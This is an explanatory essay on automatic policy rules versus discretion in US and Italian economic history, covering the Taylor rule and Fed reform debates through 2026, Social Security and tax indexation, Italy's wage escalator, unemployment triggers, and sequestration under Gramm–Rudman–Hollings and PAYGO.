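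Goodhart's law explains less of what happened in America. Congress had allowed banks across the country to pay interest on checking accounts from 1981, so people began to keep savings in them, and M1 came to include money that its owners had no plans to spend. The Fed's policy did not cause that change, but it did bring down inflation and interest rates, which made it cheaper to hold money. Whatever the cause, a relationship that had held for thirty years failed within about three years of the Fed starting to rely on it.

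Friedman saw M1 growing fast and predicted that inflation would soon return. Inflation stayed around 4 per cent. In 2003 he told the Financial Times that using the quantity of money as a target "has not been a success", and that he was no longer sure he would push it as hard as he once had.

### The Taylor rule

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, proposed a formula in 1993 that skipped the money supply and set the interest rate directly:

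i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the federal funds rate and π is inflation over the past year, both in per cent. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which real output exceeds potential output, the most the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. It is negative in a slump. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the neutral real interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

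If inflation is 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent above potential, the formula gives an interest rate of 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2, or 6 per cent. If inflation then rises to 4 per cent, the rate rises to 7.5 per cent. The rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and demand slows. If a central bank raised its rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms while prices were rising faster.

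Taylor's formula fairly closely matched what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, but he didn't want officials to follow it mechanically. Its weakest part is y, the output gap, because economists can't observe potential output and have to estimate it, and their estimates differ and change. The next table shows the interest rate the formula gives when inflation is 3 per cent. A popular variant gives the output gap a weight of 1 instead of 0.5, and *Policy Rule Legislation in Practice* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan, 2016) calls it the modified Taylor rule.

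| Estimated output gap (%) | Original rule (%) | Modified rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| −1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| −3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Two competent economists who disagree about potential output by 4 per cent will therefore disagree about the interest rate by 2 percentage points under the original rule and by 4 under the modified one.

Errors of this size have happened. In the early 2000s, Orphanides found that officials in the 1970s thought the economy had far more slack than later data showed. With their estimates, the Taylor rule gave interest rates close to those the Fed had set, so following the rule might not have prevented the decade's inflation. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues also used only data available at the time, but estimated potential output by fitting a trend to past output. By their figures, the Fed's rate was often more than 2 percentage points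 below the original Taylor rule's rate from 1974 onwards. It did not fall that far below the modified rule's rate until 1977.

### The attempt to make it law

In July 2014 Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would have required the Fed to choose a formula for its interest rate and tell Congress what it was. The Fed could pick any formula, but it would have to compare its choice with a "Reference Policy Rule" and justify any difference. The reference rule was Taylor's 1993 equation, written out in words. If the Fed then departed from its own formula, the chair would have to testify to Congress about the reasons.

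The idea returned in the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, or FORM Act, which the House passed by 241 votes to 185 in November 2015, almost entirely along party lines. The Fed would have had to submit its formula within 48 hours of each policy meeting. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would have checked whether the formula met the Act's requirements. If it did not, Congress could have called the chair to testify within a week. The Fed's policy committee could have departed from the formula if it decided that market conditions had changed, as long as it explained its reasons within 48 hours.

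The committee would formally have kept the power to set any interest rate, but critics doubted that it would have felt free to use it. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, told a House hearing in 2014 that the earlier bill was a "grave mistake" that would "essentially undermine central bank independence". Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair, thought the message in Washington would be to depart from the Taylor rule "at your peril". Ben Bernanke, Yellen's predecessor, argued in 2015 that policy should be systematic but not automatic, and said he hoped that robots would not replace the committee.

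Supporters replied that independence was not the issue. Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Fed, told senators that when officials said they would do one thing and did another, somebody ought to get an answer. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues offered statistical support. They divided the years from 1965 to 2013 into periods when the Fed's rate was close to the Taylor rule and periods when it was far away, and found that inflation and unemployment were consistently better when the rate was close. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because officials can easily stay close to a formula in calm years, and a shock such as the 2008 crisis both damages the economy and gives them a reason to depart from the rule.

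Their other exercise better shows how the law would have worked. They assumed that it had been in force since 1954 and that a gap of more than 2 points between the actual rate and the formula would have led to a summons. Under every formula they tried, the Fed would have been summoned at least once. The result also depended on details that few members of Congress would have noticed. Taylor had accused the Fed of keeping interest rates much too low from 2003 to 2005, and with the consumer price index in his formula, the gap does exceed 2 points in 2003 and 2004. Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice-chair, replied that the index should leave out food and energy, and with that change the large gaps in those years disappear. Rates from 2011 to 2013 were persistently too low by the original rule, but had no large gaps from the modified rule that Yellen preferred.

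The Fed could therefore have stayed within the law for long stretches by choosing convenient inputs. But if it had changed them too often, critics could fairly have said it was using discretion and calling it a rule. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but still think the law would have helped by making policy more predictable.

The Senate never voted on the FORM Act, and the Obama White House had threatened to veto it. In 2017 the House passed similar provisions as part of a larger financial bill, which the Senate also never passed. The rule's supporters were House Republicans and economists outside the Fed, including Taylor himself. Unlike the Fed officials who had limited their own discretion in 1979, the legislators were trying to limit the discretion of the Fed's committee, and they stood to gain influence by doing so.

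### The debate under Kevin Warsh

Central banks use the Taylor rule widely, but as a check on their judgement. Fed staff were already preparing Taylor rule calculations for policy meetings in the mid-1990s, according to the economist Volker Wieland, who worked on them. Since 2017, the Fed has regularly published the results of several such formulas in its reports to Congress. Wieland (2025), in *John Taylor and Taylor Rules in Policy*, points out that a range of these rules implied that interest rates should be higher from 2021. The Fed did not start raising its rate until March 2022, and inflation reached its highest level in four decades. This is the best recent argument for paying more attention to formulas, although the same formulas would also have meant higher rates in some years when inflation was low.

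Kevin Warsh, a critic of the Fed's recent record, became its chairman on 22 May 2026. At his first press conference, on 17 June, he announced five task forces, on the Fed's communications; its balance sheet; its data; productivity and jobs; and its approach to inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026) records that he hoped most of them would finish by the end of the year, and that he excluded the 2 per cent inflation target from the review. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026) lists some of the 15 outsiders he chose to lead the task forces, including the Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The task forces' most important recommendations would probably still need the approval of Warsh's colleagues.

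In *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces*, Jai Kedia (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Fed should choose and publish an arithmetic formula linking its interest rate to economic indicators. The Fed could revise the formula only at fixed intervals, such as its existing five-yearly review. If it departed from the formula between revisions, it would have to justify the departure in writing, provide a plan for returning to the formula and testify to Congress. Kedia does not mind which formula the Fed picks, because Cato compared several and found that they had similar effects on the economy.

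Kedia also claims that a rule would spare the Fed from guessing how much artificial intelligence will raise productivity. Estimates run from 0.66 per cent over a decade to well over 1 per cent a year. But a formula that includes the output gap still requires this guess, because potential output depends on productivity. If the economy can produce 2 per cent more than the Fed's staff think, the original Taylor rule gives an interest rate one percentage point too high. *The Fed's Five Task Forces*, from the blog Money and Banking, argues more generally that the committee relies on numbers that nobody observes.

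Robert Hetzel (2026) favours a "first-difference" rule in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The Fed would set its rate according to whether the economy is using more or less of its capacity than before, regardless of how far it is from full capacity. It would raise the rate when output was growing faster than potential. An error in the estimated level of potential output would then matter much less, though an error in its estimated growth rate would still matter. Hetzel thinks the Fed roughly followed such a rule for much of the period under Volcker and his successor Alan Greenspan, once inflation had come down.

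As Hetzel describes it, though, the committee would have to forecast spending and watch for signs of strain such as delayed deliveries and shrinking inventories. It would still be using judgement, though in a consistent way, which is very different from leaving decisions to Friedman's computer. Hetzel seems to care most about accountability. He complains that the Fed explains each decision by the latest forecast, and that a chairman can blame any bad result on outside events. He wants the committee to state its rule, debate it in public, and release transcripts after about three months instead of five years.

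In his first months, Warsh dropped forward guidance, the practice of telling markets in advance what the Fed expects to do with interest rates. He said in a speech on 28 August 2026, *In Our Time*, that such half-promises "inhibit our own freedom to make the right calls". He also declined to commit to a reaction function, a statement of how the Fed would respond to different data, saying that economists did not yet know enough to rely on something as simple as a Taylor rule. He did promise to work on "more robust rules to guide policy decisions", and he said the Fed should pay attention to the money supply, but he proposed no target for it.

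The Fed's interest rate was far below the formula's at the time. Fox Business' *What Warsh's Jackson Hole speech signals about where interest rates are headed* put inflation at 3.7 per cent by the Fed's preferred index. With an output gap of zero, the original Taylor rule gives a rate of about 6.5 per cent, while the Fed's target range was 3.5 to 3.75 per cent. For the formula to give 3.75 per cent, output would have to be more than 5 per cent below potential, or the neutral real interest rate about −0.8 per cent. Under the 2-point threshold that Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues used, Congress would have summoned Warsh. A published formula would also have given him a defence against a president who wanted lower rates, a kind of independence that Yellen overlooked in her objection.

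The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point in September and kept it at 3.75 to 4 per cent in October. The Fed's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) also announces that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will cover only strategy, with no vote on interest rates, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028. The task forces' conclusions were still pending in early November, when OFCE's *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), a commentary from a French economic research institute, reviewed their remits. So far the Fed has a fixed inflation target, adopted in 2012, and consults a set of formulas without binding itself to any of them. The committee still sets the interest rate by vote at each policy meeting.

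## Benefits, taxes and wages that adjust themselves

The US Congress went further than the Federal Reserve half a century ago, when it stopped voting on most pension increases and indexed pensions instead. Indexation automatically adjusts a payment, tax threshold or wage in line with a price or wage index. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that indexed programmes grew from 42 to 53 per cent of the federal budget between 1969 and 1977.

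Indexation was a surprising choice for politicians who needed to be re-elected, because members of Congress had been able to raise pensions in an election year and take credit with pensioners. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) used his theory of blame avoidance to explain why they gave that up. He examined six cases: Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets. He concluded that the wish to avoid blame decided whether Congress adopted indexation and shaped how it worked afterwards.

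Congressional pay is probably the best example. In 1975 Congress gave its members an automatic yearly rise so they would not have to vote for one. But opponents could still force a vote to block the rise, and blocking it was popular. Members' pay has been $174,000 since 2009. Dairy price supports failed for a different reason. The government bought surplus butter and cheese at a guaranteed price, which in the late 1970s rose twice a year with farmers' costs. Farmers produced far more than people would buy, and in 1981 Congress cancelled an increase that was about to take effect.

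The minimum wage fits Weaver's theory less well. Every vote on it angers either workers or employers, so under the theory members of Congress should have welcomed a formula. The House rejected one in 1977, and the federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Members may also have feared blame for the automatic increases, which would fit the theory, but a theory that can explain both adopting a formula and rejecting one is hard to test.

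### A rider on the debt limit

In September 1969, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for automatic Social Security increases, promising to help "remove this system from biennial politics" (Social Security Administration, *Special Message to the Congress on Social Security*, 1969). Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired the House tax committee, opposed them. His committee left them out of its 1970 bill, but the full House put them back (Ball, *Social Security Amendments of 1972*, 1973). Mills later recalled, "I told them Congress was giving up a good political plum" (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Faces Dilemma on Retiree Cost-of-Living Hike*, 1985).

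Fiscal conservatives supported indexation because they expected it to save money. Kelley and Humphreys's *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue* lists every benefit increase alongside the rise in prices. Congress raised benefits by 15 per cent in 1970, 10 per cent in 1971 and 20 per cent in 1972, or about 52 per cent in all. Prices had risen by only about 23 per cent since the previous increase, in early 1968, so a formula that only matched prices would have been much cheaper. Republicans were also in the minority in both chambers, so giving up the credit for benefit increases mostly hurt Democrats. They seem to have been motivated more by a wish to restrain other politicians than by fear of blame.

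By February 1972 Mills was running for president, and he introduced a bill that combined a 20 per cent increase with automatic cost-of-living adjustments. The government's authority to borrow was about to expire, and on 28 June Senator Frank Church proposed adding much the same plan to the bill that would extend it. Both chambers passed the combined bill on 30 June. The Social Security Administration's *1972 COLA Amendments* gives the votes as 78 to 3 in the Senate and 302 to 35 in the House. Nixon signed the bill the next day, though he complained that it failed "the test of fiscal responsibility".

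The 20 per cent increase reached pensioners in October, a month before the presidential election, with a note saying that Nixon had signed it into law. Politicians of both parties took credit for one last large increase and left later ones to the formula, which was due to start in 1975.

### Counting inflation twice

No committee in either chamber had examined the final package. It contained an error that took about two years to become obvious and five to correct.

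Social Security based a new pension on the worker's average past earnings, using a table that paid a higher percentage on the first dollars of earnings than on later ones. The 1972 law raised all the percentages in line with prices. This worked as intended for people who had already retired. But for people still working, inflation also raised their wages, which increased the average to which the percentages applied.

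Suppose the pension is 40 per cent of average earnings. If average earnings are $500 a month, the pension is $200. Prices and wages then both rise by 10 per cent, so wages buy no more than before. The formula raises the percentage from 40 to 44.

| Worker | Average earnings | Percentage | Pension | Pension needed to keep up with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired before the price rise | $500 | 44 | $220 | $220 |
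| Retires after the price rise | $550 | 44 | $242 | $220 |

After a second year of the same inflation, a new retiree gets $293, although $242 would be enough. The actual average covered many years of earnings, so the overpayment grew more slowly than in this example.

The planners assumed that wages would rise by 5 per cent a year and prices by 2.75 per cent. Rising wages would push workers into the part of the table with lower percentages, and the increase for inflation would roughly offset this. *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund*, by the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, calculates that new pensions would have stayed at about the same share of earnings under those assumptions. With other rates of inflation and wage growth, that share could have risen or fallen sharply.

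Congress had used the same method for its earlier increases, so they had the same flaw. It did less harm then because Congress paid for the increases with surplus tax revenue. Officials' forecasts assumed that wages would not rise, so when wages did rise, revenue exceeded the forecast. The automatic rule promised increases before the money came in, so officials now had to forecast wages and prices decades ahead.

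They started at a bad time, because inflation passed 6 per cent in 1973 and was nearly twice that in 1974. Congress voted another increase of 11 per cent for 1974 without waiting for the formula. A panel of experts led by William Hsiao told the Senate in January 1975 that the formula "responds irrationally to changes in the rate of inflation". The panel blamed the formula for about half of the programme's long-term deficit, and falling birth rates for most of the rest.

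The pension for a worker on average pay who retired at 65 rose from 34 per cent of final earnings in 1970 to 42 per cent in 1974. A later federal commission estimated that it would have reached 60 per cent by 2020 without a correction. Many low-paid workers would have received more in retirement than they had earned at work.

### The corrections of 1977 and 1983

In 1977 Congress separated the calculation of new Social Security pensions from the adjustment of existing ones. The formula now adjusts a new retiree's past earnings for growth in average wages and then applies fixed percentages: 90 per cent of the lowest slice of earnings, 32 per cent of the middle slice and 15 per cent of the highest. Once the pension starts, it rises with prices. Snee and Ross report in *Social Security Amendments of 1977* that this change closed more than half of the long-term deficit.

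Congress could have saved more by adjusting past earnings for prices, as a second panel under Hsiao recommended, because prices usually grow more slowly than wages. But plans were now compared with the faulty formula, whose projected long-run cost had reached 26 per cent of taxable pay. The wage-based plan would cost 16 per cent, so its supporters could present it as a large saving, even though taxes would not cover it.

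The correction also brought back the blame that a formula was supposed to prevent. People born before 1917 kept the old calculation, while those born in the next few years often got noticeably lower benefits after similar careers. The younger group, known as "notch babies", petitioned Congress for more than a decade. Kelley and Humphreys found no evidence that Congress had directly considered the comparison between the two groups.

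High inflation and weak wages soon drained the fund again, and by 1981 its trustees expected it to run out within about three years. The 1983 amendments delayed that year's benefit increase by six months, raised payroll taxes sooner than planned, and taxed up to half the benefits of better-off pensioners. They also raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but the change did not begin until 2000. Congress did not index the income thresholds for taxing benefits, $25,000 for a single person and $32,000 for a couple, and has never changed them. About one beneficiary in ten paid the tax at first, and about half did by the early 2020s.

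Openly stopping an increase was much harder. In 1985 Senate Republicans proposed skipping one yearly adjustment to save $6.8 billion. The Senate approved the idea when Vice-President George Bush broke a tie, but President Reagan then abandoned it. Republicans lost the Senate the next year, and many of them blamed that vote. This episode is better evidence for Weaver's theory than the events of 1972. Once increases were automatic, voters could see a missed one as something a politician had taken from them.

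One weak point of the repaired formula is that it adjusts earnings to average wages in the year a worker turns 60. A fall in average wages in 2020 would have lowered pensions for life for people born in 1960, and the Congressional Research Service examined this concern when the pandemic struck. Average wages rose by nearly 3 per cent that year, so Congress did not have to decide whether to override the formula.

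### Giving up a tax increase nobody voted for

Inflation also raised income taxes. Suppose the tax rate is 20 per cent on the first $20,000 and 30 per cent on anything above that. Someone earning $30,000 pays $7,000. If prices and pay both rise by 10 per cent, that person earns $33,000 and pays $7,900. The tax bill has gone up by nearly 13 per cent, although the pay buys no more than before. Economists call this bracket creep. If the threshold had risen by 10 per cent too, the bill would have been $7,700.

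Governments liked bracket creep because it raised revenue without a vote. Congress could also return some of the money every few years and call it a tax cut, much as it had used surpluses to raise pensions. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 ended this by indexing the brackets to inflation starting in 1985, a delay that kept the cost out of the first few budgets.

The Act's conservative supporters wanted to slow the growth of government by making future Congresses vote for any tax increase they wanted. Social Security indexation had removed a regular vote, but tax indexation gave a decision back to Congress, which now had to vote for some tax increases that inflation used to produce automatically. As with pensions, though, the supporters mainly wanted to restrain other politicians.

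Once so much money depends on a price index, governments can change policy by changing the index. A commission under the economist Michael Boskin estimated in 1996 that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Statisticians later introduced a "chained" index, which accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. *Automatic Cost of Living Adjustments* (Cashell, 2010) reports that it rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year less than the standard index. President Obama proposed using it for Social Security in 2013 but withdrew the proposal the next year after protests. Congress adopted it for tax brackets in 2017, which slowly raises taxes. Few people objected to the small yearly change in tax thresholds, which is much harder to notice than a smaller pension increase.

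### Italy's escalator

In Italy, employers and unions made wage rises automatic, and undoing the system took 17 years. The scala mobile, or escalator, had linked pay to prices since the 1940s. In January 1975, after years of strikes, the employers' federation under Gianni Agnelli agreed a stronger version with the three main union confederations. The employers hoped for industrial peace, and the unions wanted to protect low-paid workers from inflation, which had reached about 19 per cent in 1974.

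Every three months, each worker's monthly pay rose by the same sum for every point the price index had gained. By 1977 that sum was 2,389 lire. A rise of ten points added 23,890 lire to everyone's monthly pay, an increase of about 8 per cent for someone earning 300,000 lire and 4 per cent for someone earning 600,000. When inflation was high, this steadily reduced the gap between skilled and unskilled pay.

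It also made inflation harder to stop. If oil becomes more expensive, a country that imports it is poorer, and somebody's income has to buy less. But the escalator raised wages to mostly keep up with prices. Firms then raised prices to cover the higher wages, which triggered the next wage increase. Inflation reached 21 per cent in 1980.

Ezio Tarantelli, an economist close to the unions, proposed setting the wage increases in advance according to a lower inflation target. On 14 February 1984 the Socialist prime minister, Bettino Craxi, cancelled part of that year's increases by a decree based on a similar idea. Two of the confederations accepted the decree, but the Communist majority of the largest one did not, and the Communist Party collected signatures for a referendum to restore the lost pay. The Red Brigades murdered Tarantelli in March 1985. In June, 54 per cent of voters chose to keep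 the cut.

Craxi's decree overrode the escalator by reducing some increases but left it in place. The escalator ended on 31 July 1992, during a financial crisis, when the government, employers and unions agreed not to revive it. Bruno Trentin, who led the largest union confederation, signed the agreement and immediately offered to resign. A new system of national pay bargaining, based on the government's inflation target, followed in 1993.

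Italian inflation had already fallen to about 5 per cent by 1987, while a weakened wage escalator was still running and oil was cheap, so these decisions may deserve less credit for ending high inflation than many Italians give them. Belgium still indexes most wages and has had long periods of low inflation. Indexation probably matters most after a large shock, because it spreads one price rise to many other prices. The referendum result is still remarkable because a majority voted against restoring pay that many of them had lost.

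### Stabilizers that need no vote

An automatic stabilizer is a tax or benefit that supports incomes in a recession without new legislation. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and pays $200 of it in tax. She loses her job and receives $450 a week in unemployment benefit. Her earnings fall by $1,000, but her spendable income falls by only $350, from $800 to $450. Lower taxes and the benefit absorb 65 per cent of her lost earnings.

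On average, taxes and benefits absorb a smaller share of lost income, because many people who lose income do not qualify for benefits. In 2012 the economists Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl simulated a 5 per cent fall in everyone's income before tax. Taxes and benefits absorbed 38 per cent of the fall in the European Union and 32 per cent in the United States. When the simulated loss came from unemployment, they absorbed 47 per cent in the European Union and 34 per cent in the United States.

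Automatic stabilizers can support incomes without preventing recessions. Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis found in 2016 that American stabilizers had steadied people's consumption but done little to reduce swings in total output. In their model, the stabilizers mattered more when interest rates were near zero and the central bank could not cut rates much further.

Legislators mostly adopted progressive taxes to raise money fairly and unemployment benefits to support people who had lost their jobs. The stabilizing effect was a by-product, so these policies are weak evidence about why leaders give up discretion. Benefits that Congress deliberately tied to a recession trigger are better evidence.

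### Why extended benefits often fail to start

Most American states pay unemployment benefit for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970, federal law has provided for up to 13 more weeks when a state's unemployment is high. The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. This rate must average at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 per cent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

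The trigger has three weaknesses. It counts only claimants, so it misses unemployed people who do not qualify or do not apply. It also stops counting people who use up their regular benefits, so the rate can fall just as long-term unemployment gets worse. Finally, it compares the rate with earlier years, so benefits can shut off in a long slump when unemployment has been high for three years but is no longer rising.

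Congress made the trigger less sensitive in 1981, when it raised the threshold from 4 to 5 per cent and abolished a separate national trigger. In the recession of 1990–91, extended benefits started in only a few states, so Congress had to pass a temporary programme. In 1992 it offered states an alternative trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, at 6.5 per cent. Few states adopted it, since they normally pay half the cost of extended benefits. Many more adopted it in 2009, when the federal government temporarily paid the full cost. By late 2010 the comparison with earlier years was about to end benefits in states where unemployment was still very high, so Congress let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two.

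### Sahm's trigger and the missing vote

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed automatic payments to individuals at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest point in the previous 12 months. The first year's payments would total 0.7 per cent of national output. Her rule would have identified every recession since 1970 within a few months of its start, whereas Congress might take much longer to agree on a response.

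The next recession began in early 2020, and Congress acted within weeks, on a scale far beyond Sahm's proposal. It paid most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The $600 supplement ended on a fixed date in July, though unemployment was still above 10 per cent. Senators Chuck Schumer and Ron Wyden proposed linking it to each state's unemployment rate, but the Senate did not agree. The relief law of March 2021 also set a fixed end date, in September.

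Congress has kept this decision partly because of budget procedure. If a bill creates a permanent trigger, official forecasters estimate its probable cost over the next decade, and its sponsors may have to find the money. An emergency bill passed during a recession can usually avoid that requirement. Recession bills also let the parties bargain for other things they want, and whoever passes them can claim credit. In 2020 the Treasury printed President Trump's name on the relief cheques, much as Nixon's had appeared in the notice to pensioners in 1972.

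Pensioners notice every year whether their payments have kept up with prices, and can blame politicians if they have not. Most people who will lose their jobs in the next recession do not know it yet, so they do not lobby for a trigger in advance. Congress has been more willing to create triggers that cut spending than ones that raise it.

A false alarm in 2024 strengthened the case for discretion. In July the three-month average unemployment rate was 0.53 percentage points above its low, enough to trigger Sahm's rule. Her 2019 plan would have automatically paid out roughly $200 billion, yet output kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm had warned that the signal might be misleading because many immigrants had recently joined the workforce and not all had found jobs. A legislature could have taken that into account before deciding whether to send the money.

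As of 2026, the 1970 Act is still the basis for the permanent system of extended benefits, and Congress has not adopted the payments Sahm proposed. Taxes and regular unemployment benefits would adjust at once in a new recession, but Congress would have to vote on any general payment to households.

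## Automatic spending cuts and constitutional debt limits

Sequestration is the automatic cancellation of US federal spending when the budget exceeds a legal limit. Congress first tried it in 1985, in an Act named after the senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings. Indexing pensions had removed a yearly vote that most members enjoyed. The three senators had the harder aim of making Congress choose the spending cuts and tax increases it kept putting off.

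### Gramm–Rudman–Hollings

The federal deficit was $212 billion in 1985, about 5 per cent of national output. The Act set a limit on the deficit that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. Shortly before each budget year, officials forecast the deficit. If their forecast was more than $10 billion over the limit, the president had to cancel enough spending to remove the whole excess.

Half of the cut came from defence and half from domestic programmes. Social Security, interest on the debt and the main programmes for the poor were exempt, and Medicare, the health programme for older people, had special protection. Everything else lost the same percentage, whatever its merits. Each exemption increased the threatened cut to the programmes without one. For example, if the domestic half of a cut is $10 billion and domestic spending is $400 billion, every programme loses 2.5 per cent when none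 is exempt. If $300 billion is exempt, the remaining programmes lose 10 per cent.

The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, began in March 1986. In July the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in *Bowsher v. Synar*, by seven votes to two. The Act gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, Congress's auditor. Congress could remove him from office, so the Court held that he could not exercise executive power. The Court found that he had to interpret the Act and judge forecasts of growth and interest rates, and so rejected the argument of the Act's defenders that he only did arithmetic. It did not object to automatic cuts as such. Congress voted to keep the 1986 cuts. In 1987 it relaxed the limits and gave the calculation to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president.

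| Budget year | Limit set in 1985 ($bn) | Limit set in 1987 ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit was over the limit every year. It came close in 1987, partly because a tax reform had brought in one-time revenue. A forecast triggered the cuts, so an administration could avoid them by predicting strong growth and low interest rates. If the deficit then turned out larger, no cuts followed. Congress also moved a military payday from one budget year to another, which reduced the deficit in one of them without saving any money.

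When automatic cuts approached, Congress usually softened them. A deal after the stock market crash of October 1987 replaced a $23 billion sequester, and Congress scaled back a $16 billion one in December 1989. By the summer of 1990 the economy was weakening and the government was paying for the collapse of hundreds of savings banks. Officials estimated that the next sequester would have to exceed $80 billion and cut about a third of the spending subject to it. President George Bush gave up his promise of no new taxes, and that autumn Congress replaced the deficit limits with two narrower rules. One capped the spending that Congress approves each year. The other, called pay-as-you-go, required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. Both rules covered what Congress voted for and excluded the effects of a recession, which it could not control.

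### Why vote for a cut that few wanted

Rudman called his law "a bad idea whose time has come". Gramm later said the sponsors never wanted the cuts to happen and hoped the threat would force a compromise. Republicans would dislike the cuts to defence and Democrats the cuts to domestic programmes, so both would prefer a negotiated budget.

The wish to avoid blame also helped the Act pass. Congress passed it as part of a bill that raised the government's borrowing limit above $2 trillion, an embarrassing vote for anyone who had promised to reduce deficits. The Act let members say they had voted for a balanced budget without naming a single programme to cut.

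The legislature's power to cancel the automatic cuts weakened the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that each party rates a compromise at −4 and the cuts at −6. If those are the only choices, both parties compromise. But they can also cancel the cuts and keep borrowing, which both might rate at 0. This is the commitment problem again, except that the legislators are threatening themselves. The threat works only if someone who can block the cancellation would rather have the cuts than keep borrowing.

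### Setting the scorecard to zero

The pay-as-you-go rule of 1990 expired in 2002. Congress revived it in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, or Statutory PAYGO, again pairing the law with an increase in the borrowing limit. The Office of Management and Budget keeps two scorecards of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, one averaging the cost over five years and the other over ten. If either scorecard shows a cost for the coming budget year when Congress ends its yearly session, the president must order spending cuts to offset the larger amount.

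The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* estimates that the year's laws added $2,645.6 billion to deficits through 2030, or about $529 billion a year over five years. Over ten years, they added an estimated $4,440.2 billion, or about $444 billion a year. The Act uses the larger annual figure, so it called for $529 billion of cuts in 2026.

Most of that came from the tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025. His administration objected to the method because the law largely extended tax cuts that were due to expire. It said the law saved $1.4 trillion when measured against a forecast in which those tax cuts continued. The Office of Management and Budget still entered the official debit, though it could have avoided doing so by changing the forecast, as administrations had often done under Gramm–Rudman–Hollings.

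The cuts could not have been made in full. In August 2025, before the final figures were known, the Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects* (2025) put the required cut at $415 billion. The 2010 Act limits cuts to Medicare to 4 per cent, which would have saved $45 billion. Social Security and many other large programmes are exempt, which left only about $120 billion in other spending subject to the Act. Cancelling all of it would have brought the total cut to only about $165 billion.

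In November 2025 Congress passed a law to reopen the government after a 43-day shutdown. One clause declared that the balances on both scorecards "shall be zero", and no cuts followed. Congress had done the same a year earlier, when it erased a five-year balance of $2.2 trillion.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (September 2026), no president has ever ordered a sequester under the Act. The next table gives the report's totals for 2010 to 2025. The two columns mostly measure the same laws over different periods, so they should not be added together.

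| How the costs left the scorecards | Five-year ($tn) | Ten-year ($tn) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in the 2010 Act, mainly for emergencies | 2.48 | 2.40 |
| Exclusions that Congress wrote into later laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Balances that Congress erased | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

The Act has an escape clause for emergencies, which Congress used heavily during the pandemic. But Congress removed about four-fifths of the five-year total from the scorecards in another way, by adding clauses to later laws. Both parties used these overrides. The largest exclusion, of $3.9 trillion over ten years, was for a 2012 law that made most of President George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent under President Obama.

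### The cuts that did happen

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 came out of another fight over the borrowing limit, which had brought the government close to default. It capped yearly spending and set up a committee of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, to find at least $1.2 trillion of further savings over a decade. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would make up the amount. The Act assumed that 18 per cent would come from lower interest payments, which left $984 billion to cut over nine years, or about $109 billion a year, half of it from defence.

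The committee failed in November 2011. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's to $85 billion, but President Obama ordered them on 1 March 2013. Most defence programmes lost nearly 8 per cent and most of the affected domestic ones about 5 per cent, with only seven months of the budget year left. Agencies sent staff home without pay, including air traffic controllers in April. Flights ran late, and within a week Congress let the aviation agency move money from elsewhere to bring the controllers back. Poor families who had lost places in nursery programmes had less influence than air travellers, who include members of Congress, and got no such relief.

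The parties then eased the caps in four two-year deals, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and the caps ended in 2021. The cuts to Medicare and some other benefit programmes were supposed to be an intolerable penalty, but they continued after the caps ended because Congress routinely extended them to help pay for its deals. The Office of Management and Budget notes that these cuts were ordered for 2026 as well, separately from the PAYGO scorecards.

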